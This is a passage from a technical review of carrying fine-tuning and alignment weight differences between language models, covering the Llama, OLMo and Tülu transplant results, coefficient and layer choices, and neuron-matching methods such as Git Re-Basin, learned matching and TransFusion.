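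The fraction on MATH is low mainly because the Llama 3 delta adds much less skill at competition mathematics than the Llama 3.1 delta does. It adds 11.5 points to its own base and 10.6 to the newer one, so the transplant itself has little effect. The small loss on MMLU doesn't come from the transplant either, since the same delta lowers its own base's score by about as much.

In the other direction, adding the newer delta to the Llama 3 base raised its MATH score to 44.7%, above the 28.8% of Llama 3's own Instruct version. The delta lost about half of its effect on MMLU and more than half on GPQA. Both tests draw on factual knowledge, and the delta may rely on knowledge that only the Llama 3.1 base has.

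Deltas from later stages of post-training also worked on a related base. The Tülu 3 models descend from the Llama 3.1 base and are available after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. When Lin and colleagues added each of the three differences to the Llama 3 base, the resulting models scored 69.1%, 82.9% and 82.4% on IFEval, compared with 72.0%, 81.7% and 81.5% for the Tülu models themselves. None of the tests measured refusals, however.

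Lin and colleagues also transferred language skills between Instruct models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on Malagasy, Sinhala or Turkish and added each resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The newer model's accuracy on a translated version of MMLU rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy, but fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala. The difference didn't help in Sinhala because the newer model was already better at the language than the fine-tuned older one.

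Almost nothing transferred between model versions that were further apart. Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning Llama 2 7B raised Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score from 54.9% to 55.3%, while direct fine-tuning raised it to 70.7%. This is a poor test of whether the models need a shared ancestor, because the two models have different shapes and Lin and colleagues could add only the weights whose shapes matched.

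### Five checkpoints from one training run

Lin and colleagues ran a controlled test on five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. M1, M2 and M3 come from the first stage of pretraining, on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. M4 and M5 come from a short second stage, with better web text and more scientific and mathematical material, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting weight difference, unscaled, to the other four checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent.

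| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + difference from M1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + difference from M2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + difference from M3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + difference from M4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + difference from M5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

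The difference from M4 took the last checkpoint slightly above the result of direct fine-tuning, while the one from M1 reduced it to 19.6%. (The text of Lin and colleagues' preprint once prints 10.6% for this score. The table is right, because the preprint also reports that further training raised the score by 59.0 points to 78.6%.)

M1 is a direct ancestor of M5, yet adding M1's weight difference to M5 cut M5's score by more than two thirds. Common ancestry is therefore not enough for a transplant to work, even between models that would very probably pass any test of relatedness.

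#### Distance or ability

Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to closeness within a linearly connected region, which they inferred from the transfer scores without measuring barriers. Their other explanation is that stronger target models make better use of a transferred difference.

Their appendix assumes that the two fine-tuned models are linearly connected, and also that fine-tuning changes both bases in nearly the same way, τ_A ≈ τ_B. But the assumption about fine-tuning is enough by itself to give

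θ_B + τ_A ≈ θ_B + τ_B

which already means that the transplant matches direct fine-tuning. The assumption of linear connection does no work in the derivation. Lin and colleagues themselves list weight movement and changes in the loss landscape as underexplored.

The distance between the models' weights does not alone explain the results in the table well. M3 and M4 are only 6,000 steps apart, while M1 and M3 are 629,000 steps apart. Step counts only roughly indicate how far the weights have moved, but M1 is probably about as far from M4 as it is from M3. Yet the difference from M1 raises M3 by 7.6 points and lowers M4 by 37.0. Distance is also the same in both directions, so it alone cannot explain why the difference from M3 raises M5 by 4.8 points while the difference from M5 lowers M3 by 0.4.

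The target's ability explains some of this. M4 and M5 seem to have learned most of their mathematics in the second stage. They started 40 points higher than M3, but with the difference from M1 added, M3 scores 32.0%, M4 27.5% and M5 19.6%. That difference seems to disrupt the skills M4 and M5 learned in the second stage, which M3 does not have. When the difference from M5 is added to M3 instead, it may rely on mathematical features that M3 has not learned yet.

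The recipient's ability cannot be the whole explanation. M5 has the same ability in every row of its column, but its score ranges from 17.3% to 77.1% depending on where the difference came from. The source's ability may also matter. M1 had far more to learn from fine-tuning than M4 did, so the difference from M1 may be larger or may change other parts of the network. If it is only too large, a smaller coefficient would have reduced the damage, but Lin and colleagues added every difference in full.

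Another experiment in the same paper counts against distance as the main cause. Lin and colleagues added the official alignment delta of OLMo 2 7B, computed from the finished model, to M3. The IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, a gain of 52.6 points, which is the same as the delta's gain on its own base. On GSM8K, M3 gained 15.8 points and the delta's own base gained 18.1. So a delta from the end of training can work well on M3, even though the mathematics difference from M5 did not help it.

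But the same official delta did nothing useful for a checkpoint called M0, which had presumably been trained very little and scored 25.0% on MMLU, the level of guessing. Adding the delta raised its IFEval score by one point, but its MMLU score fell to 1.4%, which suggests that it no longer gave answers in a usable form.

The checkpoints also group less neatly than Lin and colleagues suggest when they describe M1, M2 and M3 as benefiting from one another's differences. Adding a difference from any other checkpoint lowered the accuracy of both M1 and M2 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Even direct fine-tuning lowered M1's accuracy.

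The most plausible explanation is that a difference fails when it disturbs skills the target learned after the split, or depends on skills the target lacks. Weight distance makes both problems more likely but does not determine either. Measuring the barriers would help to settle this and would take only 95 evaluations. With eleven points per line, each of the ten pairs of checkpoints needs nine evaluations between its end points, and the five checkpoints themselves need one each.

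### Reasoning vectors and copied adapters

Later work has mostly extended the method to other skills. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from those of s1-32B, a version fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They scaled this "reasoning vector" by a coefficient, added it to EZO, a Japanese relative of the same Qwen model, and tested the result on the 30 problems of a difficult American school competition. With coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the model solved 4, 6, 7, 10 and 10 problems in Japanese, and 7, 8, 13, 15 and 16 in English.

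The direction of the effect is believable, but its size isn't well established. At a success rate of one half, chance alone typically moves a score on 30 problems by almost three either way, and Oguchi and colleagues ran the test only once. They also counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. A model that reasons at length mentions more numbers, so this rule favours the long reasoning that the vector is supposed to produce. It is therefore too early to conclude that the Japanese model overtook s1-32B, which solved 9 problems in Japanese and 14 in English.

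*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) applies the idea to models that have just learned new facts. Fine-tuning on new documents teaches a model the facts, but it often remains poor at using them to answer questions. Adding a skill vector from reinforcement learning makes it better at this. The paper also criticises earlier work on reasoning vectors for giving no formal reason to expect such a vector to transfer or combine with other updates. The same criticism applies to every experiment described so far in this section.

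Many developers publish a fine-tuned model only as a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

W → W + BA

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The product BA is a task vector in compact form, so copying the adapter to another base is the same operation as adding a full weight difference.

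*On the Importance of Trivial Baselines* (ICML workshop, 2026) found that such copying consistently did better between related base models than two more elaborate transfer methods, CrossLoRA and ProLoRA. The paper that introduced ProLoRA, *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), had already found only minor differences on two text tasks between adapters that were transferred with its method, copied or trained afresh. One would expect these results if the neurons of related models are already in the same places, because a matching method would then have little to correct and its own errors could only do harm.

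In the workshop paper, copied adapters kept most of their effect on multiple-choice questions but lost much of it on translation, which requires producing many tokens in a row. A small error early in an answer can spoil everything after it, while a multiple-choice question requires only that the right option score highest. Alignment is mostly about whole answers, so a good multiple-choice result is weak evidence that a transplant worked. The Llama transplants did well on tests with long answers, so the loss is not inevitable. How much an adapter lost depended on how similar the two bases' weights were.

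### Choosing the coefficient

There is still no formula for α. Full strength was right for the Llama models and the Traditional Chinese base, half was enough for Breeze, and neither setting worked for Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning. The practical solution is to try α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and test each model on instructions, harmful requests and the target's own language or field. The prompts used to choose α should differ from those in the final test. Oguchi and colleagues list as a limitation that they had no spare problems for choosing α.

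It is risky to guess how a model will behave between tested values of α. In Chinese-LLaMA, halving the delta multiplied the average unsafe rate by more than twenty, so safety is not proportional to the size of the delta. An α of 0.75 might have given a model that refuses harmful requests in Chinese, or one that fails at both refusal and Chinese, and only a test could have shown which. It also matters which results one looks at first, because a good average over other tests does not make up for failing on harmful requests.

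The test prompts should come in more than one format. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far the joint effect of two weight differences departs from the sum of their separate effects. For one merged model, the gap was 6.9 points on programming prompts. It fell to 0.3 points when they put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the adapters, and rose to 12.5 points in a chat template not used in that training.

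A transplant also combines two weight differences, the delta and the target's continued pretraining, so tests in the aligned model's usual chat format could miss the same kind of interference. The Chinese results vary with the prompt too. With the delta added, the Traditional Chinese base scored 7.03 without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's question) and 6.04 with one.

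### Choosing the layers

One can also give each layer l its own coefficient:

θ_new,l = θ_B,l + α_l τ_l

Usually every layer gets the same α, except embedding and output layers that do not fit. Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did not test whether leaving out some layers works better, so there is no good evidence for varying α by layer. Trying four values of α in each of 32 layers would give 4³² combinations, far too many to test. If a transplant fails, a first step could be to reduce α in the layers where the target has moved furthest from the source base. Conflicts seem most likely there, but this is only a guess and needs the same tests as any other setting.

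### Fine-tuning before or after the addition

Fine-tuning afterwards can make up for even a bad transplant. Lin and colleagues added the differences to the OLMo 2 checkpoints, then fine-tuned them on the mathematics examples. M5 with the difference from M1 rose from 19.6% to 78.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.5% for direct fine-tuning without a transplant. M3 reached between 62.7% and 63.7%, compared with 60.4%. The scores also rose faster during training than they did from the plain base, so a shorter run may be enough.

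The comparison is somewhat biased towards the transplant, because the added difference already contains one full round of training on the same examples. The model has in effect had two rounds, while the directly fine-tuned model has had one. Lin and colleagues give no result for a model that was fine-tuned directly for twice as long. This hardly matters to someone who downloads a ready-made weight difference, because another organisation has already done the first round.

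They also tried carrying a difference through several releases. After each addition, they fine-tuned the model, computed a new difference from the result and added that to the next checkpoint. M5 reached 78.6% this way, compared with 77.0% when they used only the difference from M4. The preprint gives these figures as 77.5% and 77.2%, so the advantage of repeating the process is doubtful.

All of these results are about mathematics, and training after the addition is risky for safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning badly weakened the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and a transplanted model is unlikely to be more robust. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning after the addition did not improve the answers. A Chinese base with 7 billion weights scored 6.58 with the delta alone and 6.49 after further fine-tuning. It is safer to fine-tune the target on its own language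 or field first and add the delta last. If training has to come afterwards, the training data should include examples of refusals, and the safety tests must be repeated on the final model.

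## Matching neurons between independently pretrained models

Transferring a weight difference between two models without a shared ancestor requires transport by a function-preserving transformation π that lines up one model with the other. Neuron matching is the search for π. Most researchers who work on it want to average two models or understand training, so they usually report the loss barrier after matching rather than the result of a transplant.

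### The conjecture that only the order differs

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks differ in little besides the order of their neurons. As *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) states the conjecture, most networks found by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, belong to a set in which the barrier between any two networks can be removed by reordering neurons.

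The original evidence was indirect. Entezari and colleagues found that barriers between separately trained networks were statistically similar to barriers between random reorderings of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same similarity would appear if the trained networks fell into several groups that no reordering could connect. The 2021 search method also took days and lowered the barriers only modestly.

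Trying every order is infeasible, because even a small network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has (512!)³ possible orders, or about 10³⁴⁹⁸.

### Weight matching, one layer at a time

Ainsworth and colleagues look for the reordering π of model B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of model A:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²

Reordering does not change the length of θ_B, so this is the same as maximising the dot product θ_A · π(θ_B). For a network with one hidden layer, the problem is easy. One compares every neuron of A with every neuron of B by multiplying their incoming weights, multiplying their outgoing weights, and adding up the products. For the original and swapped two-neuron networks from earlier, the scores are:

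| | Neuron 1 of the swapped network | Neuron 2 of the swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 of the original | −1 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 of the original | 2 | −1 |

Keeping the stored order gives a total of −2, and swapping gives 4, so the method swaps. Choosing the best one-to-one pairing from such a table is called a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms can solve exactly.

In a deeper network the layers depend on one another. The incoming weights of a neuron in layer 2 belong to particular neurons in layer 1, so one cannot compare them before knowing the order of layer 1. Finding the best orders of all layers together is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method is known. Ainsworth and colleagues settle for an approximation:

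1. Start with every layer of B in its stored order.
2. Pick one layer ℓ and hold the orders of all the others fixed.
3. Compute the table of scores for that layer.
4. Solve the assignment problem to get the new order P_ℓ.
5. Do the same for the other layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

The table in step 3 is

S_ℓ = W_ℓᴬ P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}ᴬ)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}ᴮ

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both using the current orders of the neighbouring layers. No step can lower the total similarity, so the procedure always stops, though not necessarily at the best solution. It took 3 seconds on the network with three hidden layers and 33 seconds on a ResNet-50 image classifier. In a few tests on randomly reordered copies, it recovered the exact order after three or four passes.

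The reordering found this way carries B's weights into A's order. To move a delta from A to B, one applies its inverse.

### Where reordering works

Weight matching eliminated the barrier between two small networks trained on handwritten digits. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it did so only for ResNet-20 networks much wider than the standard version. Between two ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%.

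Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that greater width would remove the rest. One reason to expect this is that a narrow network has room for only some of the useful features, so two training runs may learn different ones. A wide network can learn most of them, so each neuron is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other network. But the narrow networks may also differ in something other than neuron order, or the search may have missed the right order. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

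The result also depends on the random order in which the layers are matched. When Crisostomi, Fumero and colleagues (2024) repeated the matching with different orders in *C²M³*, the accuracy of the averaged model varied by up to 10%. Their method updates all layers together and gives the same result every time, with about the same accuracy.

Layer-by-layer matching causes another problem when a delta is carried through several models. Matching A to B, B to C and C back to A should return every neuron to its starting place, but with this method it does not, and the errors add up along the chain. Even between two models, the match from A to B need not be the inverse of the match from B to A. With pairwise matching, matching the source directly to the final target is therefore safer than going through models in between.

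#### A pair that no reordering can connect

Ainsworth and colleagues also built a counterexample. The task is to decide whether a point lies in the upper left quarter of a square, where x1 is negative and x2 is positive. Both networks have two hidden layers of two neurons each and solve the task perfectly. Network A checks x2 in its first layer and x1 in its second, while network B does the reverse. The neurons can be reordered in only four ways, and all four leave a barrier.

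The conjecture still stands because it concerns only networks found by training, whereas Ainsworth and colleagues set these weights by hand. They conclude that training must favour solutions that reordering can connect. Their list of failures supports this, since it includes some small networks trained with too high or too low a learning rate.

Two language models may compute the same feature at different depths. If one model detects a dangerous request in layer 10 and another does so in layer 14, reordering neurons within layers cannot align the two features. A delta that acts on the feature in layer 10 of the first model will change layer 10 of the second, before the second model has computed the feature.

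### Matching by activations

One can also pair neurons by what they respond to. Activation matching runs both models on the same inputs and records the activations of a layer in two matrices, Z_A and Z_B, with one row per neuron. It then solves

maximise ⟨P, Z_A Z_Bᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing. The best P pairs neurons that are active on the same inputs. What a neuron responds to does not depend on the stored order of the layer before it, so each layer is a separate assignment problem with an exact solution.

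In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, weight matching and activation matching gave similar loss barriers, but weight matching was orders of magnitude faster and needed no data. Activation matching has almost no information about a neuron that hardly responds to the chosen text, so the match it finds for that neuron is close to arbitrary. If the goal is to transplant a refusal delta, matching on encyclopedia articles could therefore mismatch the neurons that the delta changes. Including harmful requests in the text should help.

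Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi used optimal transport for the same purpose in 2020. Optimal transport can divide a neuron of one model among several neurons of the other, rather than pairing neurons one to one. With equal weight on every neuron and no smoothing, it reduces to activation matching. Their version for weights makes one pass through the network and uses only incoming weights. Ainsworth and colleagues report that their own method does better.

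Soft matches, which divide a neuron's match among several others, are only approximate, because blending two neurons before a nonlinear function gives a different result from blending them afterwards. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* nevertheless reports that soft matches can improve the performance of mixed models. The approximation would do less harm in a transplant than in averaging, because only the delta passes through the soft match and the target's own weights stay unchanged.

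### Why transformers need more than reordering

The residual streams of two transformers can differ by a rotation G. A neuron with incoming weights w in one model then has a counterpart with incoming weights Gw in the other. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, w and Gw are usually almost perpendicular, so matching neurons by the dot product of their weights cannot find the pair.

The remedy in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* is to find the rotation first. The method collects the weights along the residual stream from both models in two matrices, R_A and R_B, and looks for the rotation G that minimises

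‖R_A − R_B G‖²

The exact solution is G = U Vᵀ, where U Σ Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of R_Bᵀ R_A. The rows of R_A and R_B must correspond, and the embedding matrices are the natural place to find such rows before the neurons have been matched. If both models use the same tokenizer, the row for "cat" in one corresponds to the row for "cat" in the other.

After the rotation, the method matches the attention heads by their matrix products, and then the feed-forward neurons.

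Even so, this procedure compares only weights, without measuring how well the mixed model predicts. The paper's final step, called learned matching, trains the transformations to lower the mixed model's loss on real data, while keeping each original model's function fixed. With this method, the paper found the first straight lines in weight space with little or no loss barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models.

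### Learning transformations of both models

Li and Shen extended learned matching to models with billions of weights. Their main change is to transform both models instead of fitting one to the other. Each training step works as follows:

1. Apply the current transformations π_A and π_B to the two models.
2. Draw a random λ between 0 and 1 and mix the transformed models in that proportion.
3. Measure the mixture's loss on a batch of text.
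4. Adjust π_A and π_B by gradient descent to lower this loss.

The search starts from the result of weight matching and keeps its ordering of neurons and heads. It changes only the continuous transformations, which are the rotation and scaling of the residual stream and the invertible matrices inside the heads.

An ordinary gradient step would soon turn a rotation matrix into something that is no longer a rotation, and the transformation would then change the model's function. Li and Shen avoid this by writing the rotation as

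Q = (I + S)(I − S)⁻¹, with Sᵀ = −S

Any S of this form gives a valid rotation, so gradient descent can change its entries freely. In two dimensions, an entry of size t gives a rotation by 2 arctan(t). Each of the invertible matrices is the product of such a rotation and a matrix that stretches space without flattening it.

Transforming both models instead of one makes good solutions easier to find but adds no new ones. Li and Shen prove that rotating A by G_A and B by G_B has the same effect on the mixtures as rotating only B by G_B G_Aᵀ. For the two Pythia models with 160 million weights, transforming both instead of one lowered the remaining barrier from 0.27 to 0.18.

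For a transplant, this means that neither transformation is enough alone. The delta must go from A's coordinates into the shared ones and from there into B's:

θ_new = θ_B + α π_B⁻¹(π_A(τ))

Li and Shen did not try this, since their aim was to merge whole models.

### The barriers between language models

Most of Li and Shen's language-model pairs are Pythia models trained on the same text collection, the Pile, with and without duplicates. The next table gives the barriers in nats per token on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

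| Method | Pythia-14M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching, one model | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely changed the barrier, and raised it slightly for the two larger pairs. Li and Shen credit this method to *Git Re-Basin* but describe a form of it that also rotates the residual stream. If they used that form for the table, a lack of rotation cannot explain the failure, and closeness of weights is a poor guide to which transformation makes a mixture work.

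Learned matching then removed nearly all of the barrier without changing any neuron's partner, although Li and Shen had allowed the search to do so. Weight matching may already have found the right partners, or the search may have been stuck, since Li and Shen describe such discrete choices as hard to optimise.

The value-output matrices matter more here than the query-key matrices. Omitting the transformations of the value-output matrices doubled the barrier for Pythia-160M to 0.37, while omitting the query-key ones made no difference.

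#### Pairs that differ more

The Pythia pairs are probably an easy case, because their training data overlap almost completely. Li and Shen do not say whether the two models in each pair started from different random weights. The barriers before matching show that the models were incompatible, but starting from the same initial weights might have made them easier to match.

A better comparison for most transplants is a pair of Llama-style models with 1.8 billion weights, one trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. Matching lowered their barrier from 7.50 to 0.55 nats. The OLMo-7B pair kept a barrier of 1.53 nats, enough to cut the probability of the correct next token to about a fifth of its original value. Size alone cannot be the reason, since Pythia-6.9B reached 0.18 nats after the same number of steps. Li and Shen suggest that differences in data, starting weights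 and optimisation may explain the gap, but they did not test any of them.

#### How much of the low barrier comes from the text

The search requires text, and Li and Shen used WikiText for both the search and the test. At 16 passages of 512 tokens per step, 50,000 steps come to about 410 million tokens. The transformations also have many adjustable parameters. In Pythia-1B, the rotation and the value-output matrices alone have about 10.5 million per model. With that many parameters, the search can shape the mixture to predict Wikipedia as well as line up features.

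The results show signs of this. The next table gives perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss in nats. The last column is calculated from the lowest and highest values.

| Pair | The two models | Lowest mixture | Highest mixture | Reported barrier | Rise from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71.3 and 64.7 | 45.4 | 82.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-1B | 17.7 and 17.6 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
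| Pythia-6.9B | 13.2 and 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Llama-style 1.8B | 15.7 and 15.0 | 11.7 | 26.7 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-7B | 10.8 and 11.6 | 9.8 | 51.8 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

A mixture of 90% of one Pythia-1B model's weights and 10% of the other's predicts Wikipedia much better than either model. The transformations preserve each model's function, so they cannot improve either model alone. But they change the effect of adding 10% of the other model, and the search found transformations that make this addition help on Wikipedia, much as fine-tuning would. The reported barrier compares these tuned mixtures with two untuned models. The Pythia barriers are two to three times as high when measured from the best mixture instead.

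Tests on other tasks avoid the problem. The next table shows Pythia-1B's zero-shot accuracy, measured without first showing the model any worked examples. Plain mixing lowered accuracy, and the last column shows the share of that loss that matching restored.

| Test | Guessing | Original model | Mixture, no matching | Mixture after dual matching | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 12% |
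| SciQ (science questions) | 25% | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% | 60% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25% | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% | 29% |

Matching removed 95% of the barrier on Wikipedia but restored only 12% to 60% of the lost accuracy. A lower barrier also didn't always improve accuracy. Learned matching of one model left a barrier nearly twice as high as dual matching did, yet its mixture scored 64.8% on SciQ. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap between barrier reduction and accuracy, and expect more text and training on the tasks themselves to narrow it.

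The method takes little compute compared with pretraining. Matching the largest pairs took about a day on four graphics cards. But it works only on models with compatible architectures, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer, which rules out most pairs of models from different companies.

### A study that found no connection

Tran and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, reached a seemingly opposite result. They reset parts of a transformer to random weights and retrained only those parts, repeating this with different random seeds. Then they matched the resulting models and measured the loss at 25 points along the line between each pair.

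When they reset only the first attention layer, matching almost eliminated the barriers, even with large datasets. When they reset the whole model, matching did this only with small datasets. It did not do so with ImageNet or three large text collections, including WikiText-103, even though they tried many orders of the attention heads and several seeds.

The two studies searched in different ways. Tran and colleagues matched the order of the heads, the matrices inside each head and the feed-forward neurons by comparing weights, without using the loss of the mixtures. They did not rotate the residual stream. Li and Shen's results with weight matching were just as bad, with 6.04 nats left for Pythia-160M. Both studies found that comparing weights fails on large transformers trained from scratch. They differ only on what a search guided by the loss can find, which Tran and colleagues did not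 test.

Resetting one layer is also a much easier problem, because all the other layers stay identical and fix the basis of the residual stream, so there is no unknown rotation to find. Within that layer, matching the matrices inside the heads mattered far more than ordering the heads correctly. On four small datasets, correct ordering alone left roughly 60% to 90% of the loss barrier, while also matching the matrices left 7% to 12%.

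The studies also set different standards. Tran and colleagues looked for linear paths between models with practically no loss barrier. The 1.53 nats that remain for OLMo-7B would fail that standard, and the 0.55 nats for the Llama-style pair might too. So loss-guided matching can make large language models far more compatible without anyone having shown that they are linearly connected in the strict sense.

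### Wide networks that connect without matched neurons

A barrier can also disappear for a reason unrelated to matching features. In earlier work on image classifiers, Akira Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks, with 8,192 neurons per layer in one case, are linearly connected without any reordering once they rescaled the output scores of each mixture by a single number, a step called temperature calibration.

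The explanation is that the two networks hardly interfere with each other. Write W_A and W_B for the next layer's weights and a_A and a_B for the activations that the two networks produce on the same input. If each network's weights ignore the other's activations, then W_A a_B = 0 and W_B a_A = 0, and an equal mixture computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B)

The mixture performs each network's computation, and the result is a scaled-down sum of the two. The scale shrinks with every layer, so the output needs calibration.

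Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, look for neuron orders that produce this effect in narrower networks. Weight matching makes the two networks as similar as possible, whereas their method minimises the interference terms W_A a_B and W_B a_A. The next table gives the accuracy of equal mixtures on CIFAR-10. The last row uses the version of their method that compares activations as well as weights.

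| | VGG-11, standard width | ResNet-20, 16 times standard width |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks, average | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Mixture, stored order | 60.9% | 82.8% |
| Mixture after weight matching | 80.4% | 85.3% |
| Mixture after minimising interference | 87.0% | 92.0% |

The method also works when the networks have learned different things. Ito and colleagues trained two ResNet-20 networks on different halves of the CIFAR-10 classes, reordered the neurons of one and added the two networks' weights. The resulting network scored 83.3% on all ten classes, while averaging the original networks' outputs scored 79.5%. Weight matching did worse on such pairs than no reordering, presumably because the two networks had few similar neurons.

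This helps with merging but would be useless for a transplant, as a four-neuron version of the two-neuron network shows. Suppose network A computes relu(x1) − relu(x2) with neurons 1 and 2, network B computes the same function with neurons 3 and 4, and the unused neurons in each have zero weights. Averaging the weights of A and B gives a network that outputs half the correct value for every input, so doubling its output fixes it. Suppose fine-tuning then doubles the x1 term in A by changing the output weight of neuron 1 from 1 to 2. Adding this change to B has no effect, because neuron 1 in B outputs zero for every input. For x = (3, 1), B gives 2 before and after the addition, while the fine-tuned A gives 5.

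All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Ito and colleagues leave language models to future work. The language models Li and Shen tested show no sign of the effect at their present widths. Their barriers before matching were 3.7 to 9.9 nats, although Li and Shen did not calibrate the mixtures. The example still matters after matching, because when a search is scored only on the loss of mixtures, keeping two features from interfering with each other scores as well as aligning them.

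### From a low barrier to a transplant

Suppose that matching has produced a transformation π from the source base to the target base. The match will not be exact, so write ε for what remains:

θ_B = π(θ_A) + ε

Adding the transported delta then gives

θ_B + π(τ) = π(θ_A + τ) + ε

The transplanted model is a rearranged copy of the aligned source model with an error of ε in its weights. If ε were zero, the transplant would be perfect. The transplant's success depends on how adding ε changes the aligned model, whereas the barrier measures the effect of gradually adding ε to the source base.

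The error ε is probably many times larger than the delta it may disturb. In Wang's measurements, post-training changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.5% on average. The weights of two independently pretrained models almost certainly differ by far more than that, even after matching.

Anyone with the three checkpoints can look at the effect directly. Start with the aligned source model, rearranged by π, and add ε in steps:

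π(θ_A + τ) + tε, with t from 0 to 1

At t = 0 this is the aligned source model, and at t = 1 it is the transplant. Running a few instructions and harmful requests at each step shows the value of t at which alignment breaks down. If alignment is already gone at t = 0.2, a better match is more likely to help than a different scaling coefficient. The test at t = 0 also checks π, because any loss of alignment there means that the transformation does not preserve the model's function.

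A high barrier after matching can make the matches look worse than they are, because averaging itself shrinks the activations. If two paired neurons have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance. At ρ = 0.5 this is 75%, and the activations shrink further with each layer. Crisostomi and colleagues averaged five ResNet classifiers for CIFAR-10 after matching and got 40% accuracy. Rescaling the activations to their normal size raised accuracy to 69% with the same matches. A transplant adds the delta to a complete target model instead of averaging two models, so it avoids this shrinkage.

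The barrier is most useful for choosing between candidate matches or source models before attempting a transplant. For this purpose, the search text should include conversations and harmful requests as well as encyclopedia articles, and the barrier should be measured on text from a different source than the search text. For a refusal delta, a match with a barrier of 0.5 nats on held-out conversations is more promising than one with a barrier of 0.2 nats on the Wikipedia articles used to find it.

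## Carrying a weight difference to an unrelated base model

A low loss barrier suggests only that a transplant might work. Since 2025 several groups have tested this directly by fine-tuning one model, converting the weight difference to suit a separately pretrained model, adding it to that model and measuring the accuracy. Nearly all of these tests use image classifiers. The best methods achieve about half the accuracy gain of direct fine-tuning, and they need labelled examples of the task.

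### TransFusion

TransFusion, the method of Rinaldi and colleagues, needs no data at all. It compares the weights of the two base models and looks for a reordering of the source that brings it close to the target:

1. Cut the query, key and value matrices of each attention layer into heads. Compute the singular values of each head's matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions.
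2. Pair the heads of the two models one to one so that their singular values differ as little as possible.
3. Within each pair, reorder the source head's coordinates to bring its weights as close as possible to the target head's.
4. Match the feed-forward neurons layer by layer, as Git Re-Basin does, and repeat the whole procedure until the orders stop changing.
5. Apply the resulting reordering π to the task vector τ and add απ(τ) to the target base.

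If Σ_i and Σ_j are the lists of singular values of head i in the target and head j in the source, the distance in step 2 is

d_ij = ‖Σ_i − Σ_j‖

summed over the query, key and value matrices. At that stage the coordinates inside the heads are still in unrelated orders, so comparing the weights entry by entry would be misleading. Singular values do not depend on the order. Unfortunately, they also ignore what a head responds to. A head with the query matrix [2, 0] reads only x1 and a head with [0, 2] reads only x2, but both have the single singular value 2.

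Step 3 suits CLIP but not most current language models, because rotary position encoding rules out free reordering within a head.

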